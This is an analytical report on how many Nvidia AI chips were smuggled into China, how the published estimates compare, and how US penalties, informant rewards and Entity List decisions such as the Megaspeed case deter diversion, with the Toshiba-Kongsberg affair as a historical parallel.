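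ChinaTalk estimated that smugglers had supplied 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. It treated each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as an H100, although some were probably A100s, so its figure for 2024 may be too high. The estimate for 2025 was very sensitive to news, rising from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced the Super Micro case.

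Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most thorough estimate so far. It puts the total diverted through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips leaving lawful supply chains and another from sales inside China, then combined them.

The supply-side calculation began with court cases and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that total. One is the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers through a buyer that prosecutors call Company-1. Epoch AI assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of these servers reached China, because prosecutors allege in the indictment that "most" did, though they specify only $510 million.

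The other is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the missing 50,000 may have been in storage or at another lawful location. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none went to China, in which case Megaspeed would add nothing to the total.

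Epoch AI then had to guess what share of diversion becomes public. Suppose the known cases, after a discount for doubtful allegations, amount to 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be 600,000 if investigators and journalists find 25 per cent of all diversion, 1.5 million if they find 10 per cent, and about 190,000 if they find 80 per cent. These figures are close to Epoch AI's result for this part of the calculation, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

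The detection rate is therefore the weakest assumption. Epoch AI's central value of 25 per cent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, not chip smuggling. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for drugs, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but it isn't enough to determine whether the rate is 15 or 50 per cent.

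Detection also depends on how hard the authorities look. Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026, and have linked the suspected network to more than $25 million in seizures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1 per cent of the gap in the trade figures for the previous two years. In the United States, unnamed insiders alleged in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* that senior Commerce officials had held up smuggling investigations. If so, investigators suspected more smuggling than the number of American cases suggests.

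For sales inside China, Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find, and got a median of 700,000. This partly supports the other figure, but several cases appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging the two calculations gave a narrower range than either had alone, which would be justified only if their errors were largely unrelated. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

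| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Sales per seller |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Growth from the CNAS figure after 2024 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Share of diversion that becomes public |

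The medians look similar partly because the later estimates reuse the CNAS model. They are not three independent measurements.

Random inspections could provide a better figure, because nobody would have to guess how many smugglers escape detection. If inspectors chose 1,000 chips at random from a complete list of sales to Southeast Asia and could not find 50 of them, about 5 per cent of all the chips sold there would be missing, with a margin of error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. But BIS lacks such a list and chooses its inspections by risk, so it cannot use their failure rate to estimate overall diversion.

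### Smuggled chips beside China's other supplies

ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power China obtained in other ways.

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
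| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the computing power inside China and 16 per cent of the total when rented servers are included. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that they make up about a third of the power inside China. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would have supplied more computing power than lawful imports and domestic production combined.

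A second ChinaTalk analyst started from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their AI models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement makes the total more believable but does little to confirm the smuggling figure, because an overestimate of smuggled chips could cancel out an underestimate of rented ones.

H100-equivalents also leave out memory, networking and software. ChinaTalk warns that Chinese chips may not perform as advertised. If they don't, smuggled Nvidia chips are worth more to their owners than the table suggests.

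The lawful supply could have grown much faster in 2026. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties. The Commerce Department approved about 880,000. Counting an H200 as about one H100, even that number would have exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Nvidia says it shipped only a limited number of H200s.

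### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia long disputed that there was a substantial trade in smuggled chips. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators reminded him of this a year later, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang had also said that the newest systems were too big to smuggle. One, the GB300 NVL72 rack, holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg.

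In November 2026 Bloomberg found one of these racks listed in Chinese loan documents. A company had offered it as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the filings placed it in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial number to a customer in Malaysia that had received the rack as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained the necessary permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. The size of the trade can't be estimated from a single rack, but this case disproves the claim that such machines can't be smuggled.

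On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he said the problem arose several sales down the supply chain, and that Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating.

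The disagreement is now about scale. In October, after a security firm identified 32 B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The security firm could not tell where the chips physically were.

Nvidia's description is defensible if diverted chips are compared with the world market, since Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. But the same number of chips makes up about a third of the computing power inside China, which is the more relevant measure because the export controls are meant to limit China's supply.

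The Super Micro indictment alone alleges that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks. If a court accepts that figure, one group of defendants diverted more than the 10,000 chips at the bottom of the CNAS range for all of 2024. The 2026 cases therefore make the lowest estimates unlikely for 2025, but they aren't enough to determine whether the total was closer to 300,000 or 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

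### Fewer goods, higher prices, delay and lower quality

No export control stops everything, so a control succeeds if the embargoed country ends up with less than it would otherwise have had. By that standard, the chip controls have probably had a large effect. Nvidia and AMD applied for licences to sell 3.4 million chips, about five times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025. The companies may have asked to sell more than their customers would have bought, but the gap is so large that unrestricted sales would almost certainly have exceeded the smuggled supply.

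The controls also raise the price. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million. At a mark-up of 50 to 100 per cent, a buyer gets half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money.

Mark-ups are hard to interpret on their own. A fall could mean that smuggling has become easier or that buyers have found a lawful alternative. When the United States allowed sales of the less powerful H20 again in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seems to have dropped. To tell which explanation is right, officials would need to look at prices and quantities together.

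There is little sign of a long delay in obtaining embargoed technology. Super Micro servers with B200 chips allegedly began moving to China in April 2025, soon after they became widely available, and by that summer the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese black market. Russia developed alternative routes within months. Unlike a Soviet ministry copying an IBM computer, a Chinese company can use a diverted server as soon as the server is connected to power and a network.

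Diverted chips also work as well as any others, at least at first. Nvidia argues that large diverted systems will fail because it refuses to service them, and Gerut quotes a spokesperson calling diversion "a recipe for failure". According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair the equipment. The Shanghai loans suggest that some Chinese lenders expect the equipment to keep its value.

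The small size of the lots may be a more serious handicap. Training a leading AI model requires tens of thousands of similar chips in a connected system, while much of the black market deals in lots of a few hundred or a few thousand. Combining these lots takes time and may leave a company with a mix of chip types. The largest alleged schemes could supply enough chips for such a system, so stopping a few major diverters would probably limit Chinese AI training more than stopping many small ones.

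## Punishing and deterring diversion

Most diverters are motivated by money, so a government can deter them if the penalty they expect outweighs the profit. American officials can seek prison sentences, fine companies, bar them from dealing in American goods or put them on the Entity List. Congress is also considering a bill to reward informants. Many of the people involved live abroad, where some of these measures work much better than others.

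### Whom each measure can reach

| Measure | What officials must show | Whom it can reach abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | A wilful violation | People who enter the United States or a country that will extradite them |
| Civil fine | A violation, whether or not intended | Companies with assets or business in the United States |
| Denial order | Usually a violation or conviction | Anyone who needs American goods, through their suppliers |
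| Entity List | Reasonable cause to suspect a risk | Named foreign parties, through their suppliers |
| Reward for informants (proposed) | Original information that leads to a fine | Possibly employees of foreign companies, if the government collects the fine |

Prison is the hardest penalty to treat as a business expense. The maximum sentence is 20 years, but prosecutors need the defendant in custody. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan. It has treaties with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but these generally cover only acts that both countries treat as crimes. Malaysia's 2025 permit rule for AI chips may make extradition easier because it made undeclared onward shipments an offence there too.

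BIS can impose a civil fine without proving intent, but Lawfare, a legal website, reports that it is reluctant to fine a company without evidence that the company knew about the violation. Collecting a fine is also difficult if a foreign company has no American assets.

A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in exports covered by US rules, and bars others from supplying them. It usually follows a violation, as when the Commerce Department barred Werner Bruchhausen in 1981. The Entity List has a lower threshold. According to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), officials need reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that a party has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

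A committee of the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A mistaken listing could therefore last a long time.

Denial orders and listings work through suppliers, who break the law if they ship without permission, so BIS doesn't have to find the foreign company's owners or its money. But the owners can register a new company under another name, which BIS then has to discover and list separately.

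### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of the 1980s shows how allied governments punished a serious breach of export controls. It involved an illegal direct sale rather than diversion through a third country, but it raised the same problem of punishing foreign sellers.

John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, had warned Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, for machines that could make quieter propellers. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba Corporation. The trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, agreed to supply the computers to guide the machines.

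*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes five contracts signed in 1981 that covered four milling machines, the Norwegian controllers, servicing, and finder's fees for Wako Koeki. The machines could control their movement along nine axes, which allowed them to cut the complex curves of a propeller. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese licensing office that it was exporting a two-axis model, which CoCom allowed, to an electric utility in Leningrad. Some of the equipment ended up in a nearby naval shipyard.

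Japanese officials did not question the application or notice that a different machine had left the country. Japan had about ten people handling 200,000 licences a year, or roughly 80 per person each working day.

Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the machines, apparently without any Western intelligence service noticing. According to Japanese officials, the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office then demanded money to keep quiet. Nobody paid him, and in December 1985 he allegedly wrote to CoCom to report the sale. Pentagon officials said they had instead discovered the sale from a series of clues.

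In May 1987, 17 months after the reported letter, Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. It also barred C. Itoh, the trading company that had handled the export, from selling machine tools to the bloc for three months, and reprimanded Wako Koeki. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned, although Wrubel found no evidence that the parent company had known about the sale.

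The criminal penalties were light. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two former executives suspended sentences of a year or less. Wrubel values each machine at $4 million to $5 million, which makes the four machines worth $16 million to $20 million and the fine about 0.1 per cent of the sale. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Some other employees could not be prosecuted because Norway's two-year time limit had already passed.

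American export law did not cover the sale because the goods were wholly foreign, but Congress could still threaten the sellers' access to the American market. Ten members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate approved a ban on all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years. Toshiba's American sales were at least $2.3 billion a year, so even a two-year ban would have cost it sales worth more than 200 times the price of the machines.

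American companies lobbied hard against the ban. Apple depended on Toshiba for a printer, and IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T also opposed the measure. The Reagan administration feared that punishing allied companies would weaken CoCom and invite retaliation. The law Congress passed in August 1988 was much narrower. It barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred their parent companies only from US government contracts.

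An import ban would have had little effect on Kongsberg, because it sold almost nothing in the United States apart from missiles for the Navy. Such a ban would not threaten most companies that divert AI chips either, because their owners may never sell anything to an American customer.

Both governments also tightened their laws. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three, and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed heavier penalties, controls on technology and services as well as goods, and three more licensing staff for an office of six. Its proposal to extend the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten was probably the most useful change, because the reported letter reached CoCom four years after the parties signed the contracts.

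### The dispute over submarine detection

A Pentagon official estimated that the machines had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its lead. Another estimate put the cost of modifying American detection equipment at more than $10 billion. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO had been able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them only from 10 miles. If so, the area a listening post could cover had shrunk to one four-hundredth of its former size.

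Japan disputed the American view of the damage, and there were good reasons to doubt it. The quieter Victor III submarines had begun entering service in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and Wrubel notes that Soviet engineers had made advances of their own. American officials first thought that the nine-axis machines made submarine propellers, but later decided that these made propellers for aircraft carriers, and that smaller five-axis machines, which Toshiba had reportedly sold in 1984, made the submarine ones.

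The machines probably helped make some submarines quieter. But a propeller is only one source of a submarine's noise, and the public estimates did not separate the propellers' effect from that of other improvements. This made the estimates a poor basis for the compensation that some senators wanted from the companies.

### How large a fine has to be

American fines for export violations are now much larger than the one in Tokyo. Gerut reports that in February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-production equipment, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a South Korean subsidiary. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the maximum civil fine for large shipments.

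To see whether such a fine deters, suppose a trader makes a 20 per cent profit, or $2 million, on a $10 million shipment and would be fined $20 million if caught. The expected fine equals the profit when the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, so diversion is profitable on average only if the chance is lower than that.

More generally, diversion stops being profitable when *p* exceeds *m*/*k*, where *m* is the profit and *k* the fine, both as multiples of the shipment's value. The threshold rises if the profit is larger, or if the government collects the fine late or only in part. A trader who could earn 10 per cent a year on the money would treat a fine due in five years as equivalent to paying about 62 per cent of it today.

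| Profit on the shipment | Fine of twice the value, paid at once | Same fine, paid after five years | Same fine, but the government collects only a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 16% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | Never deters |
| 100% | 50% | 81% | Never deters |

A defence lawyer told Gerut that most export cases take years to develop. Profits on AI chips can also be well above 20 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled servers are marked up by 50 to 100 per cent, although several middlemen may share the mark-up and each has costs. If a single trader kept it all, the threshold would be at least 25 per cent, which is Epoch AI's central guess for the share of diversion that becomes public. Officials do not fine everyone whose activities become public.

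Deterrence is stronger if officials also seize the shipment before the buyer pays, because the trader then loses the purchase price too. In the first example, this lowers the threshold from 10 per cent to about 6. Detecting one shipment can also expose earlier ones. If a trader makes ten shipments and detection of any one would bring fines for all ten, a detection rate of just over 1 per cent per shipment makes the scheme unprofitable. Searching a company's old records can therefore strengthen deterrence, provided that the time limit for penalties hasn't expired.

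### Companies that cannot pay

The calculation holds only if the company can pay the fine. Applied Materials can, but a shell company with a rented office and $100,000 in the bank cannot pay $20 million. If its owners have already withdrawn their $2 million profit, they still profit even if BIS is certain to catch the company, and doubling the fine would not change that.

Recent penalties suggest that large fines mostly fall on established companies. Gerut counts almost $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced over 12 months for transfers of semiconductor technology to China. Applied Materials accounts for 60 per cent of that. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million after admitting that employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university. Neither company resembles the small resellers and front companies in the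 AI chip cases.

In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said monetary penalties in export cases had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. They gave no amounts, and a few large settlements could account for much of such an increase. They also said 17 people and companies had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations, which is probably a better guide to the risk a smuggler faces.

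Deterring the owners of a shell company requires the threat of prison. In the Super Micro case, Willy Sun has pleaded guilty, but his co-defendant Steven Chang has not appeared in court. A scheme's organisers can lower their risk of prison by staying abroad and leaving the American purchases to someone else.

When officials cannot reach the organisers, they can still put pressure on the companies the organisers depend on. A server builder, bank or freight company has assets to lose, so the threat of a fine gives it a reason to refuse suspicious business. The threat is weaker for a manufacturer several sales away, because it is usually liable only if it knew about the diversion.

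### Paying informants

Outsiders may not discover a violation until the goods have gone. Lawfare reports that the research firm TechInsights found that an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei appeared to have been made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. By the time TSMC reported the violation to American authorities, millions of chips had gone to China.

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025 to reward people who report such violations. An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also protect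 informants' confidentiality, forbid retaliation against them, and fund the programme entirely from fines.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026. A House committee had already approved a companion version on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but the House does not seem to have voted on it by early December. Lau and colleagues do not include the bill in their list of chip measures that are candidates for the year-end defence package. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three chip bills in the Senate's version of that package, but not this one. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

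An informant in a case like that of Applied Materials could receive between $25 million and $76 million, which could persuade a senior employee to risk a career. The bill's stated exceptions cover terrorists, criminals and federal employees doing their jobs. They don't seem to rule out foreigners, so a warehouse worker in Malaysia might qualify. The Wako Koeki manager reportedly wanted payment for his silence, and a reward might have given him a reason to go to the authorities sooner.

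But an informant promised 30 per cent of a fine gets nothing if nobody collects the fine, so the reward would appeal most to employees of large, solvent companies and least to people inside a front company. Congress could correct this by paying a fixed sum for information that leads to a seizure or conviction, or by giving informants a share of the value of recovered chips. More tips would also add to the investigators' backlog.

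### The Megaspeed case

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, shows how slowly officials can act even when they don't need a conviction. According to the two departments' joint statement, Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, whose relationship with Nvidia's chief executive later drew wide attention to the case. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the same month.

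The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, in late 2025 according to Lau and colleagues. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. That was 17 months after the visit, and four days after a new rule had made licences compulsory for AI chips going to those countries. The listing still made a difference, because BIS now presumes it will refuse licences for exports to the seven companies, and the restriction covers everything under its regulations, as The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports.

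Nvidia's own ban did not bind other sellers, so it could not replace a listing. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The number it bought is not public, so nobody outside the investigation can say how much harm the delay did.

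Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but "Commerce has the pen". The committee that decides on listings has at most five members and needs only a majority, so the four agencies had enough votes if they all sit on it. In that case, Commerce, which chairs the committee, must have held up the decision by some means other than voting. Commerce has not explained the delay.

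The listing rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or could become involved in diversion, but it does not state that any of them has diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to review its compliance. Another listed company, MSFusion, had said a week earlier that it had no ownership links with Megaspeed, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

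Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions is also on the list, called the decision "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Company records in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* show that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* adds that Apex had provided Megaspeed with millions of dollars. These dealings show close financial ties, but they are also consistent with Alibaba renting computing power from Megaspeed, which US rules then allowed.

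McGuire also questioned whether the listing covers Nvidia's chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesman replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a licence is now unlawful, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Commerce Department adds Singapore firm and six others to entity list*. BIS is probably right about the best chips, because a separate rule already gives it worldwide control over them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* suggests that the listing may still not cover less powerful foreign-made chips.

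### When to list a company

Officials sometimes have good reason to delay listing a company publicly. A suspect who learns from a listing that the government is watching may destroy records, move money or warn partners. Toshiba Machine's managers burned incriminating files after they learned that the sale had been discovered. If officials hold off for a few months, investigators may be able to follow a shipment to its real buyer. Prosecutors may also not want to reveal the evidence behind a listing before a trial.

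In Megaspeed's case, this argument was much weaker after June 2025. Once agents had questioned the chief executive and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, Megaspeed knew it was under suspicion. A listing would have revealed little more, and it would have bound every supplier. RedState, citing The New York Times, reports that the Justice Department later asked Commerce Department agents to pause their work, which may have been a normal way to protect a criminal case. But pausing interviews would not have required the government to let sales continue.

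Diplomacy may also have played a part. The administration suspended the rule on listed companies' affiliates as part of a trade truce with China. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. The administration had also dropped proposed restrictions on Alibaba's cloud business. It may have judged that a stable truce mattered more than any single listing, but if smugglers expect such pauses, the list deters them less.

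Relations with Singapore gave Washington a reason to move faster. Singaporean authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments, and two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington gave them little. Gulf News cites a Bloomberg report that she is now in China, where neither country can easily question her. A government that takes a political risk to help the United States may be less willing to do so again if its own requests go unanswered.

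Listing companies too early can also harm them. A data-centre operator that can't buy American chips may lose its customers long before it can clear its name, and mistakes are hard to correct because removing a company from the list requires a unanimous vote. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed forcing a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. Applying such a deadline to every case would stop cases from dragging on, but it could also push officials to list companies on thin evidence or clear them before investigators have finished.

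BIS can instead privately notify particular suppliers that they need a licence to sell to a named customer, as it did in 2022 when it told Nvidia to stop shipping its best chips to China. A notice to Nvidia and the main server builders in June 2025 would have restricted Megaspeed's supply without publicly accusing it. But the notice would have missed smaller resellers that BIS did not know about, so officials would still have needed to decide within a few months whether to list Megaspeed or let it resume buying.
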